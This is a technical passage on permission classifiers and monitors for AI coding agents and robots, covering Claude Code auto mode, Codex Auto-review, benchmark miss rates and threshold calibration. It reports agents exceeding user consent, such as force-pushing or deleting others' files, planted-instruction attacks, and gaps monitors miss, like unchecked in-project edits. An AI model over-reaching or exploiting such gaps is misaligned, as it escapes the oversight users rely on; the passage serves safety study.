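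The ratio was low only because the untrained agent kept trying to enter the forbidden zone. Once it had learned to stay out, about one observation in 100,000 was catastrophic. If the researchers had started with an agent that had already learned this, they would have needed $0.8 \times 100{,}000 \times 120$ seconds, or about 110 days without a break, to teach the network one very simple concept.

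So the better an agent behaves, the harder it is to collect examples of its mistakes. The researchers suggest pre-training an agent in simulation to seek out catastrophes, which would lower $\rho$. Another remedy is a classifier that needs fewer examples. A language model can already predict fairly well what a delete command does, so a designer who uses one as the classifier can describe the dangers in writing and save the few real examples for testing.

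### How auto mode checks an action

Anthropic took this approach with auto mode in Claude Code. Most actions never reach the classifier. The user's rules for particular commands apply first. Claude Code then allows read-only actions and edits to files inside the project folder, which programmers can review through version control. The classifier judges nearly everything else, including most shell commands, web requests and the use of outside services. A user's older rules could let almost any command skip the classifier, so Claude Code suspends any broad enough to run arbitrary code, such as one that allows every Python command.

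The classifier is a language model with a written policy. As of November 2026, Anthropic's product documentation, *permission modes*, lists dozens of actions the classifier blocks by default, including production deployments, mass deletion of cloud storage and irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session. Anthropic says it instructs the classifier to judge an action by its real effect rather than its wording, and to treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user approves it.

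The check has two stages. A fast filter answers yes or no in a single token, with instructions to block when in doubt. If the filter finds no problem, the action runs. Otherwise, the classifier reviews the same material, reasoning step by step before it decides. Reasoning takes more time and compute, so Claude Code uses it only on the small share of actions that the filter flags.

The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, which are the commands and other operations the agent requests. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations because they could mislead the classifier into a bad decision, for instance if the agent argued that the user had implicitly agreed. It also removes the results of commands and web requests, where an attacker could plant instructions.

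Anthropic tested the classifier with other combinations of inputs. It did worse on a set of over-reaching actions when it was also given the agent's messages and tool results. When it was given only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangers but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

When the agent cancels a job by its number, a classifier that doesn't see the results of earlier actions can't distinguish a number the agent found in a search from one it made up. Claude Code has since given the classifier some of the missing facts without relying on the agent's account of them. For example, before a command that would discard unsaved changes to the code, Claude Code checks for such changes itself and passes the result to the classifier.

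When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If the classifier doesn't return a decision, Claude Code blocks the action.

### Error rates and the question of consent

Anthropic published error rates for the March 2026 version. The dangerous actions were 52 real cases in which the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had allowed, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send data where it didn't belong.

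| Measure | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False positives, 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses, 52 real over-reaching actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses, 1,000 artificial data leaks | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage removes about 95% of the filter's false alarms, but it lets through about one in nine of the over-reaching actions the filter had caught.

The labour formula helps explain why there are only 52 real cases. Each one requires an agent to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone to notice and label it. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the 17% figure runs from about 9% to 30%. The set also includes only actions that an employee refused or a later review flagged. It omits dangers that nobody noticed, which may be harder for a classifier to detect too.

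In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of code changes, and the agent responds with a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. The classifier identifies the force-push as destructive but treats the request as permission, although the user never mentioned overwriting anything. In other cases, it treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one later. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the instructions, but every change did more harm than good.

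According to Anthropic's current documentation, a user who wants to lift a block has to name both the action and what makes it dangerous, such as the branch that a force-push would overwrite, so "You can force-push" is not enough. The approval normally covers one action. The classifier model has changed since March, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5, so the published rates may no longer describe the product.

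### Red-teaming and harm in real sessions

In August 2026, Anthropic reported on attempts to strengthen the classifier. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into recordings of real coding sessions and shared the ones that succeeded. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more facts about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

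That figure combines attacks Anthropic had studied with others Apollo had kept back, so it partly measures how well Anthropic fixed known problems. The attacks Anthropic had never seen are a better test, and on those the new version caught about half of what the old one had missed and missed about 2% of what the old one had caught. Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as a miss rate for ordinary use, because the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. The results also don't show whether the classifier has become better at judging consent.

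The same report compares harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 under manual approval and in auto mode. A language model graded sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, using a ten-point scale on which deleting rows from a production database scores 7. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm that scored 7 or higher and that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

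These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't measure the risk in an ordinary session. Because users choose their own mode, the two groups may also have been doing different work. For *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) interviewed an engineer at the software company Gusto who switches out of auto mode when working on live infrastructure and checks each step by hand. If many people do the same, manual sessions include more work that could cause serious harm, and would look worse even if both kinds of supervision were equally good. Anthropic's other comparison, a controlled study with 1,053 paid testers, avoids this problem, but it tests human attention more than the difficult judgements about consent.

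Vorwerck also reports that about 10% of Gusto's sessions included a denial and takes this as evidence that the classifier is useful. That figure doesn't separate correct overrides from false alarms. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless checked actions has a 10% chance of at least one denial.

### An 81% miss rate

Ji, Li and colleagues independently tested auto mode in April 2026 and found that it missed 81.0% of over-reaching actions (*Measuring the Permission Gate*, 2026). Their benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 requests for routine maintenance of software systems, such as cancelling jobs, restarting services and deleting old files or branches. Each request has a clear goal but leaves open which items the agent may touch or how much risk is acceptable. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and the researchers checked each one against an answer key of permitted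 targets.

Part of the gap between 81% and Anthropic's 17% comes from actions that skipped the classifier. Of the 253 actions, 36.8% were edits to files inside the project folder, which auto mode allows without a check. In these tasks, such an edit could have the same effect as a command the classifier would have checked. Among the 160 actions that reached the classifier, it missed 70.3% of the over-reaching ones and blocked 31.9% of the legitimate ones.

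These figures make it possible to estimate how much the skipped actions matter. Every over-reaching action that skips the classifier counts as a miss. If $x$ is the share of over-reaching actions that reached it, then

$$(1-x) + 0.703x = 0.81,$$

so $x$ is about 0.64. If the classifier had checked the rest and done equally well on them, the overall miss rate would have fallen by about 11 percentage points, to 70.3%. The remaining gap of 53 points has to come from something else, most likely the choice of cases. Ji and colleagues chose ambiguous requests on purpose, and they describe their result as reflecting a different workload, not as contradicting Anthropic's figure. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the launch announcement from March, had already warned that the classifier might allow risky actions when the user's intent is ambiguous.

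### Rules that nobody stated

A classifier may fail on an ambiguous case because it judges badly or because it lacks the information to judge well. Yang, Zhou and colleagues separated these two causes in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (November 2026). They ran AmPermBench on Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code, coding agents that each have their own automatic checker. Of the over-reaching actions that reached a checker, Claude Code's checker missed 54%, Codex's missed 93% and Qwen Code's missed 80%.

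Of the 143 over-reaching actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files belonging to a range of tickets. The answer key allowed deleting only the user's own files, but the request didn't mention owners. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files, and the checker approved.

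The researchers then added one sentence to each request, for example saying that the agent may delete only files belonging to a particular person and project. They resubmitted the same recorded actions with and without the sentence.

| Product | Misses, original request | Misses, limits stated | False positives, original request | False positives, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
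| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, which changing the threshold on the same signal can't achieve. The gain is probably larger than it would be in practice, because the added sentences came from the answer key and were always complete and correct. Claude Code's rates also rest on only 24 over-reaching actions, and its checker judged them inconsistently, missing 13 in the original run, then 10 and 16 when the researchers resubmitted the same requests.

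Nobody told the classifier the rule it failed to enforce, so blaming it may be unfair. A careful colleague wouldn't know the rule either, but could ask. Anthropic's instructions also favour asking, since they treat whatever the agent picked for itself as unauthorised. By that standard, the classifier should have blocked the deletion. But the legitimate actions followed from equally vague requests, so blocking on vagueness alone would have stopped those too. In the original runs, Codex and Qwen Code blocked a slightly larger share of legitimate actions than of over-reaching ones, although the differences could be due to chance.

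A more capable model didn't solve the problem. When Yang and colleagues replaced the checkers in Codex and Qwen Code with stronger models from the same companies, misses rose slightly. In Claude Code, misses fell from 10 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused to answer in the reasoning stage and the product treats a refusal as a block. False alarms on a separate set of 224 legitimate actions rose from 23 to 134.

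The experiment also tests the decision to hide tool results from the classifier. Using a common procedure with ten model settings, Yang and colleagues found that tool results didn't reduce misses when requests were vague, but cut the miss rate from 9% to 2% when the limits were explicit. They mattered most when an agent cancelled a job by its number, because only an earlier search result showed whose job it was. With explicit limits, the checkers missed 60% of over-reaching cancellations without tool results and 4% with them. Hiding tool results, which Anthropic does to protect against planted instructions, therefore causes more additional misses as users get better at stating what they allow.

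Even with complete information, Codex's checker still made one kind of mistake, which was to approve some actions it had rated as poorly authorised. The checker rates both how well the user has authorised an action and how risky the action is. In one run with the limits stated, it gave 76 of the 84 over-reaching actions a low authorisation rating. It blocked all 46 of those that it also rated high-risk, but approved 16 of the 30 it rated medium-risk, usually because it judged the effect to be small or reversible. A designer who wants permission to be a firm requirement has to prevent a lower risk rating from overriding it.

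The added sentences helped the agents even more than the checkers. When all three agents repeated the 128 tasks with the limits stated, none proposed an overreaching action.

### Judging what a command does

A classifier can also fail because the command's text doesn't show what the command will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command meant to delete temporary files before rebuilding a program. What it deletes depends on a configuration file in the project, so the same command might delete only temporary files in one project and the whole source code in another.

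The Caper system runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and records which files the command changed, which protected files it read and which network connections it attempted. A language model then compares this record with the user's request. If the model approves, the changes stay. Otherwise Caper restores the earlier state and tells the agent why.

To test Caper, Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks in which a tool the user asks for secretly destroys a file. Each had a harmless twin with the same request and command. Inside Claude Code, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm with auto mode's checking procedure and 6.9% with Caper. Auto mode's procedure raised false alarms on 3.9% of the harmless twins, and Caper on 2.0%. Both procedures used an OpenAI model as the classifier, so the figures compare the procedures but don't measure Anthropic's product as sold.

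Caper's own approver was stricter without the record of effects, but that didn't make up for the missing information. It blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins and still let 17.6% of the dangerous tasks end in harm. With the record, it blocked 1.0% of the harmless twins and let 7.8% of the dangerous tasks end in harm. The sandbox added about half a second to each command that Caper allowed.

Running the action first works only if the system can undo it. Caper can restore files in its own copy of the workspace, but it can't unsend a message or repair a remote server, so it cuts off the network and reports the attempted connection. The only equivalent for a robot is a simulation, which may predict the effect incorrectly.

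### OpenAI's Auto-review

Codex uses a classifier more sparingly. It runs the agent in a sandbox, which by default limits the agent to certain folders and blocks network access. The agent acts without review inside the sandbox but must request approval to act outside it. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes how a second AI agent answers these requests in place of the user.

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
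|---|---|---|
| What the classifier checks | Most actions other than reading and editing project files | Requests that would otherwise need the user's approval, mostly to leave the sandbox |
| Results of earlier tool calls | Hidden | Visible, and the reviewer can look up more |
| The agent's explanations | Hidden | Visible, except for its private reasoning |
| After repeated blocks | Asks the user after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | Ends the agent's turn after 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews |

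Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and the other 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted people 720 times.

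An approval rate of 99% doesn't show that the decisions were right, since a reviewer that approved everything would approve 100%. To measure safety, OpenAI tested the reviewer on artificial cases. It missed 9.7% of over-reaching actions and 0.7% of actions prompted by planted instructions to run code or send data out. The miss rate for planted instructions rose to 9.8% when the researchers included instructions to delete or tamper with data, although they considered most of the additional misses too minor to block.

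Comparing 9.7% with Anthropic's 17% doesn't show which product is better, because one figure comes from artificial cases and the other from real ones. On AmPermBench, where both products received the same requests, Codex missed more. But each checker judged its own agent's actions, and Codex's agent proposed 84 over-reaching actions, while Claude Code's proposed 24.

There is better evidence that Auto-review reduces the danger from planted instructions. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, attacks on an OpenAI model succeeded 19.03% of the time without a reviewer and 5.83% with Auto-review. The test shows little about Anthropic's classifier. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even without it.

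Trębacz and colleagues state that Auto-review does not defend against an agent that deliberately hides its intentions. Such an agent could make a request look harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where nothing reviews its actions.

### The five cases under a danger classifier

In case A, a classifier can allow the car to overtake even if the expert never would, because the people labelling its examples only judge whether an action is acceptable, and passing a slow vehicle on a clear road is acceptable. A nervous labeller could still teach it to block all overtaking. The classifier also needs enough examples of oncoming traffic to tell a clear road from a dangerous one.

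In case B, a classifier for catastrophes ignores the ring, and a safety critic might too. To prevent failed attempts as well, someone has to label movements near the peg. If one movement in 1,000 wedges the ring and the other values are the same as in Pong, the labour formula gives about 27 hours of watching. Learning to tell a good placement from one that is slightly off would probably take far more than the 120 examples used for Pong, and a person may not see the error until the ring is stuck.

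The padded hall in case C is as unfamiliar to an image classifier as the top of the Road Runner screen was to the Blocker. A threshold low enough to catch almost every danger makes a false alarm more likely. A language model might do better if its instructions include the fact that no flight path in the hall can cause damage, because it wouldn't have to infer this from strange images.

Saunders and colleagues left catastrophes like Case D out of their experiment. They used only what they call locally avoidable catastrophes, which a supervisor can prevent by changing course just before they happen. To help in Case D, a classifier would have to learn that entering the valley is dangerous, and it can learn this only from a labeller who looks that far ahead. Once the aircraft is trapped, a classifier may block every action, as a risk limit can. One of the 2017 implementations avoided this by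 never blocking the action that the Blocker rated least likely to be catastrophic.

Anthropic designed auto mode to block deletions of shared branches, as in Case E. The command's text shows that the branches are on the server, and the user never named them. In Codex, deleting them would require network access, so the request would go to the reviewer. But a classifier can mistake a phrase like "clean up old branches" for consent, and deleting branches is one of the four kinds of task on which AmPermBench found so many misses.

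If the classifier blocks the command, the agent can ask the user which branches to delete. If the user's reply names the shared branches, the classifier should then allow the command, although Yang and colleagues found that Claude Code's checker still blocked three deletions of remote branches that the request had explicitly allowed.

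## Choosing a threshold between false alarms and missed dangers

Whichever signal a trigger rule uses, someone has to set its threshold. If the signal rises with danger, a higher threshold means fewer false alarms and more missed dangers. The best threshold depends partly on how well the signal works. It also depends on how common dangerous actions are and how bad each kind of mistake is, and the signal contains neither of these.

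### Two overlapping distributions

Signal detection theory describes the choice of threshold with two curves. Suppose a classifier scores how dangerous each proposed action is. The scores of safe actions follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and those of dangerous actions follow a bell curve of the same width with an average of 2. The curves overlap, so some safe actions score higher than some dangerous ones, and no threshold separates the two groups completely.

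The table shows the error rates at four thresholds. The last column is for a better classifier, which gives dangerous actions an average score of 3.

| Threshold | False-positive rate | Miss rate, average 2 | Miss rate, average 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 16% | 16% | 2.3% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 50% | 16% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 84% | 50% |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of dangers caught against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold. The AUROC scores quoted earlier for robot failure detectors are areas under such curves. Moving the threshold only exchanges one error for the other along the same curve, whereas a better signal raises the curve, so that more dangers are caught at the same false-positive rate. At a threshold of 2, for example, the better classifier misses 16% of dangers instead of 50%, with no extra false alarms.

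Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, measured this difference on a small language model solving mathematics problems step by step. One signal came from a separate model trained to grade each step. The other needed no extra model because it used the probability the solving model gave to its least likely token in the step. At false-alarm rates of about 30%, the grader caught more than 90% of the wrong solutions, while the token-probability signal caught about half.

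Anthropic's figures for Claude Code suggest that adding the reasoning stage to the fast filter both improved the signal and made the classifier less likely to block. The false-positive rate fell from 8.5% to 0.4%, while the miss rate rose from 6.6% to 17%. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, reaching the same false-positive rate by changing only the filter's threshold would have raised the miss rate to about 41%. This estimate depends on the assumed curves and on miss rates from only 52 cases.

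### What each mistake costs

Let $p$ be the probability that a proposed action is dangerous, given its score. Let $c_F$ be the cost of a false alarm and $c_M$ the cost of a missed danger. Overriding has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,c_F$, since it wastes something only if the action was safe. Letting the action pass has an expected cost of $p\,c_M$. Overriding is cheaper when $p\,c_M > (1-p)\,c_F$, which rearranges to

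$$p > \frac{c_F}{c_F+c_M}.$$

In case E, suppose an unnecessary question to the user wastes one minute, and restoring shared branches that nobody meant to delete takes eight hours, or 480 minutes. The threshold is then 1/(1 + 480), or about 0.2%. The 30% chance of a misunderstanding that we assumed earlier is far above that, so the agent should ask.

The fallback largely determines $c_F$. Anthropic points out that a false alarm in auto mode usually leads to just one retry. If every false alarm ended the session and destroyed an hour's work, the threshold in case E would be 60/540, or about 11%. A fallback that loses little work makes it sensible to override on much weaker evidence.

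The threshold should also vary with the action, because using one threshold for every action means treating all dangers as equally harmful. If the agent is about to delete a temporary file that takes one minute to recreate, a false alarm and a missed danger do equal harm, so the threshold is 50%.

The cost rule needs a true probability, which a raw score seldom is. Converting a score $x$ into a probability requires the base rate $b$, the share of all proposed actions that are dangerous. If $f_D(x)$ and $f_S(x)$ are the heights of the dangerous and safe curves at that score, Bayes' rule turns the condition into

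$$\frac{f_D(x)}{f_S(x)} > \frac{1-b}{b}\cdot\frac{c_F}{c_M}.$$

Suppose a missed danger is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the right-hand side is about 1, so the best threshold is where the two curves cross. For the weaker classifier in the table, that is a score of 1, and the classifier misses 16% of dangers. If danger becomes ten times rarer and nothing else changes, the best threshold rises to about 2.15, and the classifier misses 56%. So a designer who minimises expected loss should tolerate a higher miss rate as the agent gets safer, though this may be hard to explain to someone harmed by a miss.

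If a person has to deal with each override, it also takes up that person's time, whether or not the alarm was right. Let $h$ be the cost of that time. The condition becomes

$$p > \frac{c_F+h}{c_F+c_M}.$$

With a five-minute call, the threshold in case E rises from 0.2% to 1.2%. Hoque and colleagues count both the delay of switching between tasks and the time the human spends in control as part of the burden of an intervention.

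The formulas so far assume that an override always prevents the harm. If it works only with probability $r$, then $c_M$ in the denominator becomes $r\,c_M$. In case D, the aircraft trapped in the valley, $r$ is zero. The threshold is then at least 1, which no probability can exceed, so overriding is never worthwhile. The advantage rule gives the same answer.

### Why most alarms can be false

When dangerous actions are rare, most overrides can be false alarms, as in the earlier example of 1,000 actions. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 1,000 of the actions that reach Claude Code's classifier is dangerous. Anthropic's results don't include the true share. Applying the published error rates to a million actions gives the following results.

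| Per million actions | Both stages | Fast filter alone |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers caught | 830 | 934 |
| Dangers missed | 170 | 66 |
| False alarms | 3,996 | 84,915 |
| Share of overrides that are right | 17% | 1% |

The fast filter alone would catch 104 more dangers and raise 80,919 more false alarms, or 778 for each extra danger caught. That is worthwhile only if a missed danger does more harm than 778 false alarms. If the agent loses ten seconds retrying after each false alarm, 778 of them take about two hours, a small loss compared with a lost database. If a person has to read each alarm, the burden is much greater, and people may start to dismiss alarms that are nearly always wrong.

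Error rates per action also understate how often a user will run into a false alarm. In a session with 200 safe actions, each with an independent 0.4% chance of a false alarm, the probability of at least one is

$$1-0.996^{200} \approx 0.55.$$

To bring that down to 5%, the rate per action would have to be about one in 3,900. With the fast filter alone, a session of this length would average 17 false alarms, and roughly a quarter of these sessions would reach Claude Code's limit of 20 denials.

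Real false alarms are probably not independent, because an agent that has had one command blocked may well propose a similar one. Clustering would concentrate the same number of false alarms in fewer sessions. If false alarms were independent and occurred at a rate of 0.4%, only about one in 79,000 sessions of 200 actions would have three in a row. When Claude Code blocks three actions in a row, those actions probably have something in common.

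The chance of a miss also grows with repeated attempts. If a blocked agent tries the same dangerous step in three different ways, and each attempt has an independent 17% chance of getting past the classifier, the chance that at least one gets through is 43%.

The 17% miss rate has a confidence interval of about 9% to 30%, so the 170 missed dangers in the table could be anywhere from about 90 to 300. Even if the classifier had caught all 52 dangerous actions in the test, the true miss rate could still be almost 6%. Narrowing the interval to five percentage points on either side of 17% would take about 220 dangerous cases. The false-positive rate comes from 10,000 actions, and its interval is only 0.29% to 0.54%. Designers can therefore usually measure how often a rule raises false alarms far more precisely than how often it misses dangers.

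### Matching a budget of requests

Researchers often don't know how harmful each kind of error is or how common danger is, so they also set thresholds directly from recorded scores. The simplest way is to decide how often the human can help. In ThriftyDAgger, the user chooses a budget $\alpha_h$, the share of steps on which the robot should request help. Hoque and colleagues then set the risk threshold at the $(1-\alpha_h)$-quantile of the risk estimates for all states the robot has visited, and set the novelty threshold the same way. If the budget is 1% and the robot has visited 1,000 states, each threshold is set so that ten of those states exceed it.

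Since either test can trigger a request, the two together can flag up to 2% of visited states. The budget also counts requests, but the human may stay in control for many steps after each one. Cai and colleagues set AIM's threshold at the 95% quantile of its learned disagreement score, so that about 5% of the agent's recorded states would trigger a call. If takeovers lasted six steps on average, that rate would be enough to produce the 24% of steps that the expert controlled in their driving test.

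Cai and colleagues object that some earlier methods, including ThriftyDAgger, require someone to specify a desired rate of intervention, but the 5% in AIM is a similar choice. AIM differs in that it recalculates its threshold after each expert demonstration, and its calls to the expert can still stop if the agent's current states score lower than those in its records.

A quantile threshold controls the supervisor's workload but does not guarantee that requests match the dangerous states. Some states always have the highest scores, so they trigger requests even if the agent would handle all of them perfectly. If 3% of states are dangerous but the threshold allows requests in only 1%, at least two thirds of the dangerous states will pass without a request, no matter how good the signal is.

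### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration also uses a quantile, but chooses it so that the resulting error rate has a proven limit. Suppose a designer has recordings of 99 runs in which the agent did nothing dangerous, and wants at most 5% of future safe runs to contain a false alarm. The designer notes the highest score in each run, sorts the 99 values from lowest to highest and takes the 95th as the threshold. With $n$ runs and a target of $\alpha$, the threshold is the value in position

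$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up.

If a new safe run comes from the same source as the others, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. That score exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top five places, so the probability of a false alarm anywhere in the run is at most 5%.

This guarantee holds for any signal, however poor, even when the steps within a run depend on one another. But the old and new runs must be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Because the calculation uses the highest score in each run, it also controls the build-up of false alarms over a long session. *DreamGuard* (2026), a guardrail for language-model agents, uses the method to calibrate one threshold for holding an action and another, with a stricter limit on false alarms, for blocking it.

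*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses conformal calibration to limit a different error. Its system, KnowNo, has a language model list possible next steps for a robot and assign each a probability. If someone says "place the bowl in the microwave" and there are two bowls, the options might be the plastic one and the metal one. The robot keeps every option whose probability is above a calibrated level. It acts if exactly one remains and otherwise asks a person.

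The method guarantees that the robot keeps the correct option with a probability of at least $1-\epsilon$. If the person always answers correctly, the robot's plan is right at least that often. For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues calibrate on the lowest probability given to a correct option anywhere in the sequence, so the guarantee covers the whole task. The guarantee doesn't limit how many questions the robot asks.

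In a kitchen test with a target of 85%, the robot's plans were right 87% of the time, compared with 62% when it never asked for help. It asked in 67% of cases. It completed only 76% of the tasks, because the guarantee covers choosing a plan, not physically carrying it out. Ren and colleagues also tested the planning with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards certain answer letters. Its plans were still right 87% of the time, but it needed help in 86% of cases. Calibration can make up for a poor signal, but the human has to answer more questions.

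The basic guarantee is an average over which examples the designer happened to record and which situation comes next. An unlucky set of recordings can therefore leave a system with too high an error rate for as long as it uses that threshold. To address this, Ren and colleagues use a stricter guarantee that holds for at least 99% of possible calibration sets. With 400 examples and a limit of 15% errors, this means calibrating as if the limit were about 11%. Schirmer and colleagues found that a similarly strict version caught fewer wrong solutions than the average version in their mathematics experiment. They suggest using the strict version when a single violation would be very harmful and there are plenty of calibration examples.

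With too few examples, the method sets no usable threshold. For a target of 1%, the formula requires at least 99 safe runs. With fewer, it gives a position beyond the end of the list, and the threshold becomes infinite. *ConfGuard* (2026) reports this result for a monitor of agents that predict when machines will need maintenance. With 50 engines in each half of the calibration data and a 1% limit on false alarms, the monitor never stepped in, so it met the limit but was useless.

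A monitor can also fail to raise alarms when it has plenty of data. *PrefixGuard* (2026) set its alarms to a nominal false-alarm limit of 10%, and in 25 of 48 experiments the monitor raised no alarm on any test run. It sorted situations into a few risk levels, and successful runs reached the highest level so often that raising alarms at that level alone would have exceeded the limit. On the best-performing set of tasks, the method caught 84% of failures at a false-alarm rate of 8.8%. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites *PrefixGuard* as evidence that a signal can rank runs well and still give no usable warning at low false-alarm rates. This can happen even with a high AUROC, which averages performance over all thresholds, including many that nobody would use.

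Designers can calibrate for missed dangers in the same way if they have recordings of the danger. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) does this for monitors that recognise events in a robot's sensor data. It uses recordings that each contain the event and limits the probability of missing any part of the event in a new recording. By the same formula, a 1% limit requires at least 99 examples of danger. With the 52 examples in Anthropic's test set, the lowest possible limit is about 1.9%.

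### Updating during use

A threshold calibrated in advance can't respond to what happens later. Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, use corrections from a human expert to update the robot's uncertainty as it works. Their method, ConformalDAgger, draws an interval around the robot's proposed action and checks whether the expert's action falls inside it. The width of the interval depends on $q_t$, which changes according to

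$$q_{t+1} = q_t + \frac{\gamma}{p_t}\,(\text{err}_t-\alpha)\,\text{obs}_t.$$

Here $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the expert's action falls outside the interval and 0 if inside, and $\text{obs}_t$ is 1 only if the robot sees what the expert would do, which happens with probability $p_t$. The size of the adjustment is set by $\gamma$. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, each action outside the interval widens it nine times as much as each action inside narrows it. Dividing by $p_t$ gives rare feedback more weight. The robot asks for help when the interval becomes wider than a fixed limit.

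Over a long enough time, the share of expert actions that fall outside the interval is guaranteed to approach $\alpha$. This guarantee doesn't require exchangeability, so it applies even if conditions change. But it covers only the average over time, not any particular step, so all the errors could occur together at the most dangerous moment.

The guarantee can also be loose over short periods. If the expert gives feedback on every step, the difference between the actual share and $\alpha$ after $T$ steps is at most $(B+\gamma)/(\gamma T)$, where $B$ is the largest possible error in the robot's action. With $B=1$, $\gamma=0.05$ and $T=100$, this limit is 0.21, so a target of 10% guarantees only that the share is at most 31%. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that real robots work for a limited time. Their simulated attempts lasted at most 100 steps, and the interval returned to its starting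 width before each one.

The updates worked well when the expert changed their mind. In one simulation, the expert began placing a cup in a new position in the fifth episode. With ConformalDAgger, the share of time under expert control immediately rose from about 20% to 60%, while it stayed near 30% with EnsembleDAgger's uncertainty test. The ConformalDAgger robot then learned the new position faster. When Zhao and colleagues changed the robot's starting position instead, ConformalDAgger did about as well as the other methods.

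### Accumulating evidence by betting

One suspicious action may mean little, but a long series of them can show that a run is failing. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn then Bet*, add up such evidence over time. Their system, LeBet, first learns a set of simple warning rules from past runs, such as "the agent is repeating an earlier action and the tool has returned an error". At each step, $X_s$ is 1 if any of the rules applies and 0 if none does. The evidence after $t$ steps is

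$$E_t = \prod_{s=1}^{t}\frac{e^{\lambda X_s}}{1-p_0+p_0e^{\lambda}},$$

where $p_0$ is a reference rate of warnings and $\lambda$ sets how much each one counts. LeBet stops the run once $E_t$ reaches $1/\alpha$.

The formula describes a gambler who starts with one coin and bets at every step that a warning will appear. If the chance of a warning is never more than $p_0$, whatever has happened before, the gambler can't expect to make money. The gambler then has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100 coins, by a theorem called Ville's inequality. Stopping when the gambler's total reaches $1/\alpha$ coins therefore limits the probability of a false stop to $\alpha$, no matter how many times the monitor checks.

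In the main experiment, $p_0$ was 0.78, $\lambda$ was about 0.328 and $\alpha$ was 0.01. Each step with a warning multiplies the evidence by about 1.07, and each step without one multiplies it by 0.77, so one step without a warning cancels about four warnings. The evidence reaches the stopping level of 100 after 73 warnings in a row. It takes about 190 steps if warnings appear on 88% of steps, and it tends to shrink if they appear on 78%.

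Chen and colleagues tested LeBet on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 tasks in which a coding agent must fix reported problems in real software. The agent used Ministral 3 8B, a small language model. LeBet learned its rules from 180 runs and then monitored the other 120, of which 98 would have failed without intervention and 22 would have succeeded. It stopped 29 of the failures and 3 of the successes, a false-positive rate of 13.64%, and saved 34.46% of the tokens. The success rate was 21.59% among the runs that LeBet let finish, compared with 18.33% for all 120 runs without intervention, but the number of solved tasks fell from 22 to 19.

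The false-positive rate was far above 1%, because $\alpha$ limits only the part of the risk that comes from betting. LeBet also allows for successful runs in which warnings are unusually common, and Chen and colleagues set that allowance at 10%. The total limit is therefore 11%, even if the reference rate is exactly right. Learning the rules and the rate from past runs adds uncertainty, and only 34 of the training runs were successful. With 3 false stops in 22, the 95% interval for the false-positive rate runs from about 5% to 33%, which is consistent with the 11% limit but hardly confirms it.

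LeBet's guarantee assumes that successful runs are exchangeable with one another, and likewise failed runs, but it doesn't require runs to be independent. It also assumes that swapping or leaving out training runs would seldom change the learned monitor's behaviour by much. This second assumption lets Chen and colleagues use the same runs for learning and calibration, whereas conformal methods usually set some runs aside for calibration.

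*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) uses a sequential test on robots to check whether a learned safety condition still holds. The test limits the probability of a false alarm over a whole episode to $\alpha$.

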